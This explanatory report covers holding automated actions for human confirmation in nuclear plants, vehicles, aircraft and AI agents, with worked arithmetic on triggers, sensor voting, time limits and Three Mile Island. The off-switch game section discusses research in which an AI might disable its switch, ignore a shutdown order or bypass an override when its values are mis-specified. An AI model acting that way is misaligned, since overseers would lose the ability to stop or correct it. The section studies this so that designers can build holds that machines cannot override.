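# Holding an action for human confirmation in safety-critical automation

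## What a hold is and what it is made of

In this report, a hold is a state in which a proposed action is ready but does not go ahead until some condition is met, usually a person's answer. The person can confirm, refuse or redirect the action. Designers build holds into nuclear plants, electrical controls, aircraft, driver-assistance systems and, more recently, AI agents (programs in which an AI model carries out tasks by itself). Engineers in different industries use words such as armed, selected, inhibited or pending for this state.

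Nuclear reactor startup is a simple example. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes it in NUREG-0700 (2020), its guidelines for reviewing control-room interfaces. Some new reactors divide startup into several separate sequences. An operator authorizes the first sequence, and the automation runs it and stops. The operator then checks the result and authorizes the next, and so on until startup is complete. Between sequences, the automation has its next task ready and needs only the operator's authorization to proceed.

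### States and parts

A hold is easiest to describe as a small state machine, meaning a list of the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it between them. An action is *proposed* once the automation has worked out what to do next. It becomes *pending* when a rule sends it to a person instead of straight to the equipment. This handover is called an escalation, a term that also covers passing a decision from one person to another with more authority. If the person agrees, the action is *released* and goes ahead. If the person says no, it is *refused*. If the time limit passes without an answer, the action has *expired*, and the system acts, cancels, or moves to a safe state, depending on what its designer chose.

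Expiry and refusal can look alike from outside, since in many designs nothing happens after either. They are worth distinguishing in the log, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether anyone looked at the request. Redirection needs no state of its own, because it amounts to a refusal followed by a new proposal. The NRC guidelines call for the display to show the valid options at each "hold-point" and the implications of each option. Their examples go beyond yes and no: the operator may let the automation continue, send it back to an earlier task, or have it skip a task.

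Six parts define any particular hold.

| Part | What the designer has to settle | In the reactor startup |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which actions stop and wait | The end of each sequence |
| Thing held | What the answer covers | The next sequence |
| Person asked | Who may answer | The operator |
| Information shown | What that person sees before answering | Tasks done, tasks to come, and whether conditions allow the automation to continue |
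| Time limit | How long the request stays open | None in the NRC's description |
| Default | What follows from silence | The automation stays stopped |

Changing one part of a hold can change how the whole hold works. The NRC describes a variant of the same startup in which the automation checks its own work after each sequence and continues unless it finds something unexpected. With this trigger, a smooth startup might contain no holds. The information shown to the operator also has to change. An operator who authorizes every sequence needs to see the status of the tasks, but one the system calls only when something goes wrong needs to know why it paused, because the right response depends on the reason.

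A person approves a held action as it stood when the request appeared, but the plant may have changed by the time they answer. The system can check the conditions again before it releases the action. It can also let an unused approval expire, as some electrical controls do under a scheme called select-before-operate.

### Alarms, interlocks, permissives and trips

Several older devices resemble holds, and most real installations combine them.

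An alarm informs a person but does not hold an action. The NRC's example is an alarm that sounds when an auxiliary feedwater pump, which supplies backup water for cooling, fails to start within a preset time after its start signal. The operator should respond, but no prepared action is waiting for that response.

An interlock is a device or piece of logic that prevents an action while a stated condition is unmet. For example, a microwave oven will not run with its door open. An interlock does not request confirmation, and an operator cannot override it by agreeing to the action.

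A permissive is a condition that must be true before an action may start. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets several for systems that help steer a car and control its speed under a driver's supervision. Such a system may become active only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, the system can monitor the driver's attention, and it has detected no safety-relevant failure and no conditions outside its design limits. If the conditions for staying active are later no longer met, the system must generally end its assistance in a safe and timely way. The same kind of condition can therefore serve as a permissive at the start and as something closer to an interlock afterwards.

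A trip is an automatic protective action, such as a shutdown, that occurs without human confirmation when a measured value passes a limit. The best-known example is the reactor scram, a rapid shutdown. The NRC explains that designers automate scrams and emergency core cooling because operators cannot reliably perform them quickly or well enough. The operator's main role in these cases is to back up the automation if it fails.

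A person's confirmation is only one of the conditions for an action to proceed. An interlock can still block an action the person has released, and a trip can stop it partway. For example, when a boiling-water reactor is in startup mode, the control system bypasses the scram on main steam line isolation and the scrams tied to low readings on the average-power monitors, but only while reactor pressure is below 1,055 pounds per square inch gauge. The pressure reading is a permissive on the bypass. The intermediate-range monitors' trips remain in force throughout.

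### The word "escrow"

"Escrow" is an informal name for the pending state. English lawyers used the word for a signed deed that a third party kept until a condition was met. House buyers still put money in escrow on similar terms.

Escrow is only loosely comparable to a hold in automation. An escrow agent has little discretion and must hand over the deed or the money once the condition is met, whereas the person who answers a hold is there to exercise judgment. Safety documents have their own terms. The NRC's chapter on automation uses "hold-point", and UN Regulation No 171 uses "driver-confirmed" for maneuvers that wait for the driver. The regulation does not define "escrow", and the word appears to have no settled meaning in safety engineering.

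### Levels and stages of automation

The usual way to say how much a machine may do without a person comes from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their manipulators and sensors, and set out a scale of ten levels. In the form that later became standard, the scale runs roughly as follows:

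1. The person decides and does everything.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer carries out its recommendation unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.
7. The computer acts and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer acts and reports if the person asks.
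9. The computer acts and reports if its own rules call for a report.
10. The computer acts alone and takes no account of the person.

Holds occur at levels 5 and 6. At level 5, management by consent, the automation proposes an action and may take it only after the person agrees. At level 6, management by exception, the automation acts unless the person objects. The state machines for the two can be identical except for the default, since an expired request never leads to the action under consent but always does under exception. From level 7 upward, a hold is impossible because the person learns of the action only after it has happened, if at all.

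The NRC has a five-level scale for nuclear plants: manual operation, shared operation, operation by consent, operation by exception, and autonomous operation. Its "exception" differs from the one at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In the NRC's startup example, the exception is an unexpected event in the plant, which makes the automation stop, notify the operator, and stay paused until the operator responds. At level 6, the exception is the person's objection, and the automation goes ahead unless the person objects. "Management by exception" is best kept for the level 6 meaning.

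Regulators of driver-assistance systems are now arguing about the same boundary. The 2024 text of UN Regulation No 171 distinguished driver-confirmed maneuvers, which the system proposes and the driver approves, from system-initiated ones. Before a system-initiated maneuver, the system was to notify the driver at least three seconds ahead where possible. The driver could override the steering with at most 50 newtons of force, roughly what it takes to lift five kilograms. A system-initiated maneuver under these rules is close to a level 6 hold with a three-second window.

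GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists adopted amendments meant to provide for system-initiated maneuvers. Governments later voted 41 to none to remove references to such maneuvers from the regulation's original version because of a risk of misinterpretation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The site also reports that in a 2026 discussion of further amendments, Norway's representative warned that hands-off driving and system-initiated maneuvers may bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

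A single scale doesn't show which part of a task the machine has taken over. To address this, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Automation can be high at one stage and low at another. A hold falls between the last two stages, so the machine may have done everything except carry out the decision.

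An experiment in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) illustrates these stages. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which valves leaked or stuck and sensors failed. One version of the computer aid raised an alarm with a diagnosis and left the rest to the student. Another added a list of recommended actions, which the student had to perform. Only the most automated version contained a hold, which was a hold by consent. It displayed the diagnosis and the list, and carried out every step itself if the student confirmed.

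Researchers disagree about how well such schemes predict what people will do, and the evidence is mixed on whether people check less as the machine does more. In an earlier study that Manzey and colleagues review, people whose aid acted unless they vetoed it spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses than people whose aid only recommended actions. But the veto came with a fixed time interval, so the groups worked under different time pressure, and practice effects also made the comparison less clear. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, go further and doubt that levels of automation offer useful input to the design of highly automated systems at all. The levels are still useful as a vocabulary for describing holds, although they specify little beyond the default. Two level 5 systems can differ completely in what triggers the request,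 who receives it and what that person sees.

### Why a hold needs a safe state

Waiting for confirmation can itself cause harm. A safe state is a condition in which the system can wait without causing harm. A factory robot is in a safe state when it has stopped with its arm clear of people and its load supported. Its operator can take ten seconds or an hour to answer, and the delay only reduces production.

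An aircraft in flight has no equivalent. It can cruise level or circle in a holding pattern for a while, but it cannot stop, and it burns fuel while the crew deliberates. With high ground ahead, even a few seconds of waiting may be too long. The time required for a person to notice, diagnose, decide and act must fit within the time available before harm becomes unavoidable. If it does not, a request for consent offers no real choice, and the designer has to let the machine act. Some boiling-water reactors use a middle course for emergency depressurization, with a timer that leads to the action unless operators intervene.

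Cars fall in between, because they can stop but need time and road to do it. Under UN Regulation No 171, at speeds above 10 km/h, the system must warn a driver who looks away from the road after at most 5 seconds, and give a stronger warning within 3 seconds more. If the driver still does not respond, the system must begin its response to an unavailable driver within another 10 seconds, and it eventually stops the car. Up to 18 seconds can therefore pass before that response begins, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 500 meters. The stop is also only relatively safe, since a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard to traffic behind it.

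Whether a safe state exists depends on the action as well as the machine. A reactor between startup sequences can wait an hour while the operator checks the readings. Just after a scram, the same reactor still produces roughly 6 or 7 percent of its full heat output from radioactive decay, so it is safe only while something cools it. Waiting an hour for permission to start emergency cooling could destroy the core.

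## The conditions that trigger a hold

A designer choosing what triggers a hold has to weigh the risk of letting a dangerous action through against the risk of stopping a harmless one.

### Six kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a measurement that passes a limit. When a launch team loads a rocket with liquid hydrogen, sensors measure the concentration of leaked gas around the fueling connection. If it goes above a set limit, loading stops and the team decides whether to resume, attempt a fix or give up for the day. Such leaks delayed both the Artemis I and Artemis II Moon missions, according to Aerospace America's *NASA tests redesigned SLS fitting meant to prevent hydrogen leaks* (2026). Limits are easy to state and test, but they don't catch problems that nobody thought to measure.

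A system with two sensors can trigger a hold when they disagree. The redesigned Boeing 737 MAX compares its two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If they differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps up, the software that can push the nose down stays off. Strictly, this is an inhibition and not a hold, since the pilots can't approve the nose-down command. But the same reasoning applies to a hold, because a disagreement can show that one sensor is wrong but not which one, and a person may have other evidence. Some reactors check for agreement instead, and wait for a confirmatory water-level signal before an emergency action.

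Other holds depend on the action rather than on a reading. A spacecraft's engine burn is a good candidate, because the crew can't recover the propellant and may be unable to reverse the change of course. Dobrijevic (2026), in *'Cabin leak suspected'*, reports that a warning of a possible cabin leak reached the Artemis II crew 15 minutes before a crucial burn. Astronaut Victor Glover recalled that the same warning could have changed everything if it had come five minutes later. Holding before every irreversible step allows time for late information like this, but it also means many holds during which nothing new arrives.

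A system can also hold when it meets a situation outside its design range. For a car, engineers can list the conditions in advance, as UN Regulation No 171 requires. Nobody can write such a list for a model trained on examples, so designers look for a signal that a case is unfamiliar. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* tests entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over several answers. The researchers trained a model on four of five breast-cancer subtypes and then showed it the fifth. Average entropy was 0.133 on the familiar subtypes and 0.271 on the new one. Entropy is therefore a usable warning on average, but individual scores can still overlap, so some unfamiliar cases would get past any cutoff.

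Low confidence, a closely related trigger, also catches hard cases of a familiar kind. The system in *Thyroid nodule and lymph node metastasis assessment from ultrasound images* can flag scans for special attention when its probability score falls in a middle range, such as 0.4 to 0.6. *MultiRetNet*, which describes a model that grades diabetic eye disease, proposes sending low-confidence results to a more senior reviewer before any referral. Both rules work only if low confidence goes with a high chance of error.

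The last kind of trigger is a lost communication link. A remotely piloted aircraft that loses radio contact typically circles, or flies a route its operators loaded beforehand, until the link returns. The operators can't confirm an action while the link is down, so the aircraft relies entirely on this default behavior.

### Voting between sensors

Engineers often install two or three sensors and set a rule for how many must signal before the system responds. "One out of two", written 1oo2, means either sensor is enough. "Two out of three", or 2oo3, means any two must signal.

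Suppose each sensor independently misses a real problem with probability *p* and gives a false signal with probability *q*. A 1oo2 system misses a problem only if both sensors miss it, which has probability *p*². It triggers falsely if either sensor gives a false signal, which has probability 1 − (1 − *q*)², or 2*q* − *q*².

A 2oo3 system misses a problem if at least two sensors miss it. There are three possible pairs, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*) of missing it while the third sensor detects it, and all three miss it with probability *p*³. The total probability of a miss is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The same calculation for false signals gives 3*q*² − 2*q*³.

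| Rule | Missed demand | Spurious trigger | Missed, if *p* = 1% | Spurious, if *q* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor (1oo1) | *p* | *q* | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two (1oo2) | *p*² | 2*q* − *q*² | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two (2oo2) | 2*p* − *p*² | *q*² | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two of three (2oo3) | 3*p*² − 2*p*³ | 3*q*² − 2*q*³ | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two sensors, a designer can reduce one kind of error only by roughly doubling the other. A third sensor reduces both, which is why two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting is so common. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes a pipeline with a section rated to only 48 bar. The valves shut only when two of three pressure sensors read 48 bar, and either of the two valves is enough to stop the flow. This trip happens without human confirmation, but the arithmetic is the same when the vote triggers a request for confirmation.

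In a real plant, *p* grows with time, because a sensor can fail silently and stay failed until the next test. If such failures occur at a rate λ and tests come every *T* years, a single sensor is out of action for an average fraction λ*T*/2 of the time. The chance that both sensors of a pair have failed by time *t* after a test is about (λ*t*)², which averages λ²*T*²/3 over the interval. Three sensors form three pairs, so the average for 2oo3 is λ²*T*². For a failure rate of 0.02 a year and a yearly test, the chance of a missed demand is 1 percent for one sensor, about 0.013 percent for 1oo2 and 0.04 percent for 2oo3.

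These figures are too low, because sensors don't fail independently. Ice can block all of them, or one technician can miscalibrate the whole set. Engineers allow for this by assuming that a fraction β of failures affects every sensor at once, which adds βλ*T*/2 to the chance of a missed demand. If β is 5 percent, the 1oo2 figure rises to about 0.06 percent and the 2oo3 figure to about 0.09 percent. Shared failures now account for more than half of each, so adding more sensors of the same type would help little. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) sets out the fuller formulas from the IEC 61508-6 standard, which also include repair times and a separate β for faults that the equipment detects itself.

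False triggers follow the same pattern. If each sensor gives a false signal once in 50 years, a 1oo2 system triggers falsely about once in 25 years. For 2oo3, Ye ignores simultaneous independent false signals because they are so rare, and counts only shared failures, which cause about one false trigger in 1,000 years. Ye complains that safety engineers often neglect the false trigger rate and that the main standards give no formulas for it. This neglect harms safety as well as business, because operators who see too many false triggers lose trust in the protection and may bypass it, and every unnecessary restart is another chance for human error.

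### Rare dangers and false holds

A false hold usually does less harm than a false shutdown, which may justify setting a sensitive trigger and having people review the holds. Whether this works depends heavily on how rare the danger is.

Suppose a system proposes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. A detector catches 90 percent of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It raises 90 justified holds, misses 10 dangerous actions, and raises 9,999 nuisance holds on the 999,900 harmless actions. About one in 112 of the 10,089 holds is justified.

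If each hold takes a reviewer 30 seconds, the reviews take 84 hours in total, or 56 minutes for each dangerous action caught. The effect on the reviewer's habits may be worse than the lost time. A reviewer who approved every request without reading it would be right 99.1 percent of the time and would see little from day to day to suggest that anything was wrong.

A more sensitive detector barely raises the share of holds that are justified. Even at 100 percent sensitivity, only 1 percent of the 10,099 holds would be justified. The false-positive rate matters far more, and would have to fall to about 0.009 percent before half of the holds were justified. One way to lower it is to require two independent detectors to agree, as in 2oo2 voting. That leaves 81 justified holds and about 100 false ones, so nearly half are justified, but missed dangers rise from 10 to 19. Two detectors that use the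 same data will also tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. The same arithmetic applies to classifiers that screen the actions of AI agents.

### When waiting pays

So far we have assumed that the reviewer always judges correctly and that the only drawback of a hold is the reviewer's time. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) offers a simple model of when a hold is worthwhile. The paper studies whether an AI system would let people switch it off, but its model has the same structure as a hold by consent.

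A robot with one possible action can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action has some value *U* to the human, which may be negative, and switching off is worth zero. The robot aims to get the human the best result, but it is unsure what *U* is.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1 on average. A perfect reviewer allows the good cases and stops the bad ones, so waiting yields 0.7 × 10 = +7. The benefit of waiting is therefore 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a rational human, the benefit equals the smaller of the expected gain from the good cases (here 7) and the expected harm from the bad ones (here 6). It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the action could turn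 out good or bad.

Now let the reviewer err at rate *e*, blocking good actions and allowing bad ones equally often. Waiting yields

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*,

less a cost *c* for the delay. Waiting beats acting when *e* is below (6 − *c*)/13. If delay is free, even a reviewer who is wrong 46 percent of the time is just about worth asking. If delay costs 2, the limit falls to 31 percent. If it costs 6, no reviewer is good enough.

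This tolerance comes from the large expected harm in the example. If the action were good 99 percent of the time, with the same payoffs, acting now would yield 9.7 and a perfect reviewer would raise that only to 9.9. A reviewer who erred more than about 2 percent of the time would then do worse than no review. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes the limiting case in which the human would change nothing, so asking only lowers the payoff.

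A good trigger changes these odds before the reviewer sees anything. In the example with 1,000,000 actions, suppose a harmless action is worth +1 and a dangerous one −1,000. A flagged action then has an expected harm of about 8.9 and an expected gain of 0.99. Without a reviewer, the best policy is to refuse it, and any reviewer who errs less than about 10 percent of the time does better than refusing every flagged action. An unflagged action has an expected harm of only 0.01, so a delay that reduces the action's value by 1 percent cancels the benefit of even a perfect review.

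### Assumptions and replies

The result for a perfect reviewer assumes that the robot and the human want the same outcome, and that the robot's beliefs about the possible values are sound. It also assumes that the human knows what the action is worth and chooses rationally. Finally, it assumes that asking causes no loss, that the game lasts one round, and that the human's answer is the robot's only new source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide.

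They also relax the assumption of rationality. Their example is that a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. In their model, an imperfect human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond derive an exact threshold for this case in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026). If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β now measures how erratic the human is, the robot should wait when |μ| is at most σ²/(2β). With σ = 10 and β = 5, it should wait if it expects a value from −10 to +10. Doubling β halves that range.

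Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a designer can strengthen a robot's incentive to wait by making it more uncertain, but that uncertainty beyond what the evidence supports lowers the value the robot produces.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an AI assistant deciding whether to book a hotel. The booking's value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once yields 40 on average, and asking a perfect reviewer first yields 40.5. If the reviewer has an error rate *e*, asking yields 40.5 − 41*e*, so booking without asking is better when the error rate is above about 1.2 percent. Neth points out that a hold differs from ordinary advice because the assistant can't hear the answer and then override it. The threshold for asking depends on the assistant's own confidence, so an assistant that is wrongly sure about a permanent change to the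 environment would also conclude that it need not ask.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) find a similar trade-off. When people give imperfect orders, a robot that works out what they want can outperform one that obeys literally, but the advantage shrinks if its model of the person is wrong. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave consider repeated decisions in which each question is a burden. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be safe but practically useless, so the best policy skips some questions. They think the resulting behavior may still be cautious enough to avoid the worst outcomes.

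Unequal information changes the answer even when the reviewer makes no mistakes. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a person wants to delete files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the AI knows which of the two its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

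| | Code for old system | Code for new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person's best policy is to approve only on the new system, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI runs the old-system code at once and waits only with the new-system code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Always waiting does worse because the approval request doesn't state which system the code suits. If it did, the person could approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal if the person knows everything the AI knows. Giving the person only some of the missing information has less predictable effects, and in some cases makes it optimal for the AI to wait less often.

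Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) challenges the assumption that the robot's beliefs are sound. In its example, there is a 10 percent chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the robot's model of human values. A robot with this error has no incentive to obey a shutdown order, and the resulting losses make the human's expected value for the whole game negative. A hard-coded override that forces the robot to obey raises the expected value to 0.9, unless the robot can bypass it. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also builds in deference, ranking it above the task as a goal so that it doesn't depend on the robot's uncertainty.

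Carey's objection is the most practical one for most equipment in this field. A designer normally fixes the hold in advance, so the machine does not decide whether to wait. The designer can then use the game to calculate where holds do more good than harm. The argument for keeping holds outside the machine's control is that its own estimate of the risk may be wrong. Agrawal and colleagues also show that agents that would each wait when alone can stop waiting when their actions interact, although this does not happen if the combined value of their actions is simply the sum of the individual values.

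### Learning which cases to hand over

A designer can derive the trigger from data instead of writing it by hand. The older approach is selective prediction, in which a model answers some cases and abstains on the rest. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow's 1970 work on weighing the penalty for an error against the penalty for declining to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for a handover, the model should answer only when its chance of being wrong is at most 10 percent.

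Researchers describe such a system by its coverage and selective risk. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases the model answers and selective risk as its average loss on those cases. A stricter cutoff lowers coverage and, if the confidence score is reliable, also lowers selective risk. In the breast-cancer study, accuracy was 78.7 percent when the model answered every case, 88.6 percent when it answered the 70 percent it was most confident about, and 93.9 percent when it answered the most confident half.

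A model's accuracy on the cases it doesn't hold can be misleading. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports a test on images of the digestive tract in which accuracy rose from 68.3 to 85.2 percent when the model kept only the quarter of images it was most confident about and handed over the rest. Most of the improvement came from recognizing normal images. The model found only 61 percent of the abnormalities among the images it kept, and the images it handed over contained most of the abnormal cases. A trigger like this can clear some easy normal images from a doctor's list, but treating everything the model keeps as settled would be unsafe.

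Cases handed to a human still need a correct answer, so *READY or Not* (2026) argues for judging the model and its human review path together. Suppose a doctor would be right on 95 percent of the endoscopy images, hard or easy. The doctor and model together would then be right on about 92.6 percent, and the doctor would still read three quarters of the images. The arrangement would therefore save the doctor time but reduce accuracy. *RADE* (2026) measures this trade-off in money by adding up the expected costs of the first answer, retries, human reviews and failures for each request. Delay should be counted too, since a medical system that abstains too readily could hold up care, as *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* warns.

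For language models, how well a confidence cutoff works depends largely on how the confidence score is computed. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested small models that check their own answers. On a set of science questions, with one model answering 80 percent of them, using this check instead of the average probability of the words in the answer cut the error rate from 36.9 to 27.1 percent. On questions built around common misconceptions, the error rate fell only from 44.4 to 39.5 percent, and a score based on total probability did better, at 37.5 percent. A cutoff tuned on one kind of task may therefore fail on another. Any method also looks more accurate if it answers fewer questions, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares models trained to abstain with simple confidence cutoffs when both answer the same share of questions.

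Learning to defer takes into account how likely the person is to be right, whereas selective prediction considers only how likely the machine is to be wrong. Training penalizes the system for the machine's errors on the cases it keeps and for the person's errors on the cases it hands over, with an added penalty for each handover. The system should therefore learn to hand over a case only when the person's likely advantage in accuracy outweighs the handover penalty. If the machine is 60 percent likely to be right and the person 55 percent, the machine keeps the case despite its low confidence. If the figures are 90 and 99 percent and the handover penalty is equivalent to 5 percentage points, the case goes to the person.

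*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested the idea on small photographs in ten categories. Three simulated experts, built from real human labels, each labeled some categories accurately. The comparison system kept every case where its confidence was at least 50 percent and sent the rest to an expert at random. The learned system chose experts who were substantially more accurate on the cases they received. The result supports learning whom to ask as well as when, though the researchers built the differences between the experts into the test.

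*To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) considers cases in which the machine and the person each hold part of the evidence. If a diagnosis depends on a scan that only the machine has read and a history that only the doctor knows, both may be wrong on their own, and even a perfect choice between their answers can't fix that. The doctor needs to receive the machine's finding along with the case.

Learned triggers also depend on records of people's past answers. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) aims to reduce the number of records needed. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its analysis assumes fixed conditions and leaves out changes in the experts' behavior and limits on their availability. Both are common in practice, and research on them is recent. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts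 whose accuracy changes, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) with experts who already have a queue. A trigger trained on the answers of rested reviewers would keep sending them cases at the end of a long shift, when they may no longer judge better than the automation.

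## How long the system waits, and what happens if nobody answers

The designer of a system that asks for confirmation decides in advance how long it will wait and what it will do if no answer comes. Both choices depend on how the time available compares with the time a person needs. In the NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2006 draft guide to what nuclear plant staff do during fires, the time available starts at the first cue that an action is needed. The time a person needs includes diagnosing the problem, fetching tools, walking to the equipment and checking that the action worked.

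The guide also separates feasible actions from reliable ones. An action that a crew finishes in time in one attempt out of three is feasible, but it is reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate. A time limit that only the quickest crews can meet gives most people too little time to answer.

### The 30-minute rule

Nuclear regulators in Britain and western Europe expect a plant's automatic systems to keep it safe for roughly the first 30 minutes of an accident. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, states that if a fault needs a response within about 30 minutes, safety systems should start automatically and work without human help. If people have a role later, the company that runs the plant must show that the automatic systems can keep the plant safe until then,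 for example because the tanks hold enough cooling water.

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) has a similar rule for reactors. If a design needs operators to act within the first 30 minutes, the company must justify this and provide written procedures that crews regularly practice on a full simulator. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) guidance on safety analysis is less strict about the number. It gives 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant as examples of a suitable minimum.

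WENRA counts its 30 minutes from the event that begins the accident, while ONR, the British regulator, counts from the moment the plant indicates to the operator that a safety system is needed. For many accidents the two moments nearly coincide. But if a slow leak takes ten minutes to produce an indication, the operator has only 20 minutes to think under WENRA's rule and still has the full 30 under ONR's.

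Suppose the indication appears at minute 1, and analysts estimate that the crew will have diagnosed the problem and planned a response by minute 13. The analysts still can't assume in the safety case that the crew will act before minute 31. If the action takes 6 minutes, the crew finishes at minute 37, which is acceptable if the safety system can start as late as minute 45 and still bring the plant to a safe state. If diagnosis would last until minute 41, the analysts must use that later time. The crew would then finish at minute 47, which is too late, and the designer would have to automate the action or change the plant so that it can wait longer.

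Actions in the plant take longer because someone has to travel. ONR has no fixed 60-minute allowance for them. When the control room directs the work, analysts allow at least 30 minutes for diagnosis, then add time for communication, travel and the work itself. A 5-minute call, a 15-minute walk and 20 minutes of work would make the total 70 minutes, so the IAEA's 60-minute example can be too short.

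There are several exceptions:

- Older British plants can rely on earlier action if they show that automating it is not reasonably practicable and that the crew has enough time.
- The rule does not apply to severe accidents beyond those the plant was designed for, or to probabilistic risk studies, which use best estimates of response times.
- Simple jobs may need much less time. ONR's example is a crane driver, who is already controlling the load, faces few possible faults, and can make any of them safe by stopping.
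- The 30 minutes do not start again each time new information arrives during the same accident.

ONR describes the 30-minute rule as a design principle and states that the figure does not come from measurements of how long operators need. The rule is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a sudden event, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. The figure is therefore somewhat arbitrary, but a designer can apply it before anyone has written a procedure or trained a crew. ONR also cautions that time is never the only influence on how well operators perform, and may not be the main one.

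### Estimating the chance of no answer

Risk analysts try to estimate how the chance of a response grows with time. One common formula for the probability that a crew has not responded in time is

P = 1 − Φ(ln(*t*/*m*)/σ).

Here *t* is the time the crew has to respond, excluding the time needed to carry out the action. *m* is the median response time, by which half of crews have responded. σ describes how much response times differ between crews, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The formula assumes that the logarithm of response time follows a bell curve, so most crews respond fairly near the median, but a few take several times as long.

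With a median of 10 minutes, the chance of no response is as follows:

| Time available | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 15 minutes | 21% | 31% |
| 30 minutes | 1.4% | 8.5% |
| 60 minutes | 0.02% | 1.3% |

Doubling the time from 15 to 30 minutes cuts the failure rate by a factor of 15 if σ is 0.5, but by less than 4 if σ is 0.8. A designer therefore can't set a time limit from the average response time alone. Training that helps the slowest crews may do more good than training that speeds up every crew slightly.

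Much of the support for this formula comes from experiments in the 1980s, in which the Electric Power Research Institute, a utility-funded US research body, timed licensed crews in control-room simulators. An earlier model had used separate curves for routine, rule-based and unfamiliar tasks, but the simulator results did not support that division, and analysts switched to curves of the form above.

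Simulator trials measure typical response times well, but they are poor at measuring how often crews respond very late or not at all. If 20 crews face the same simulated accident and all respond in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Showing that it is below 1 percent would take about 300 crews with no failures. Few plants could find that many, so analysts extend the response-time curve beyond the data. Crews in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, which probably makes them quicker than a crew on an ordinary night shift.

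The formula also counts only late or missing responses. A crew that acts promptly but does the wrong thing counts as a success.

### Three Mile Island

Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania acted quickly and did the wrong thing. On March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down within seconds, but a relief valve that had opened to reduce pressure failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began forcing water into the reactor system.

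The operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor that controls its pressure. Their training had taught them not to let the tank fill. They thought the system had too much water, but steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water into the tank. Less than three minutes after the emergency pumps started, the operators shut one down and cut the flow from the other to a trickle. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve to stop the leak. By then water no longer covered the top of the core, and about half of the core eventually melted.

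The pumps started automatically, without waiting for confirmation. The accident is still relevant to holds because the operators could stop a correct automatic action when they did not understand the state of the plant. More time to answer would not necessarily have helped, since they believed they already knew the right answer.

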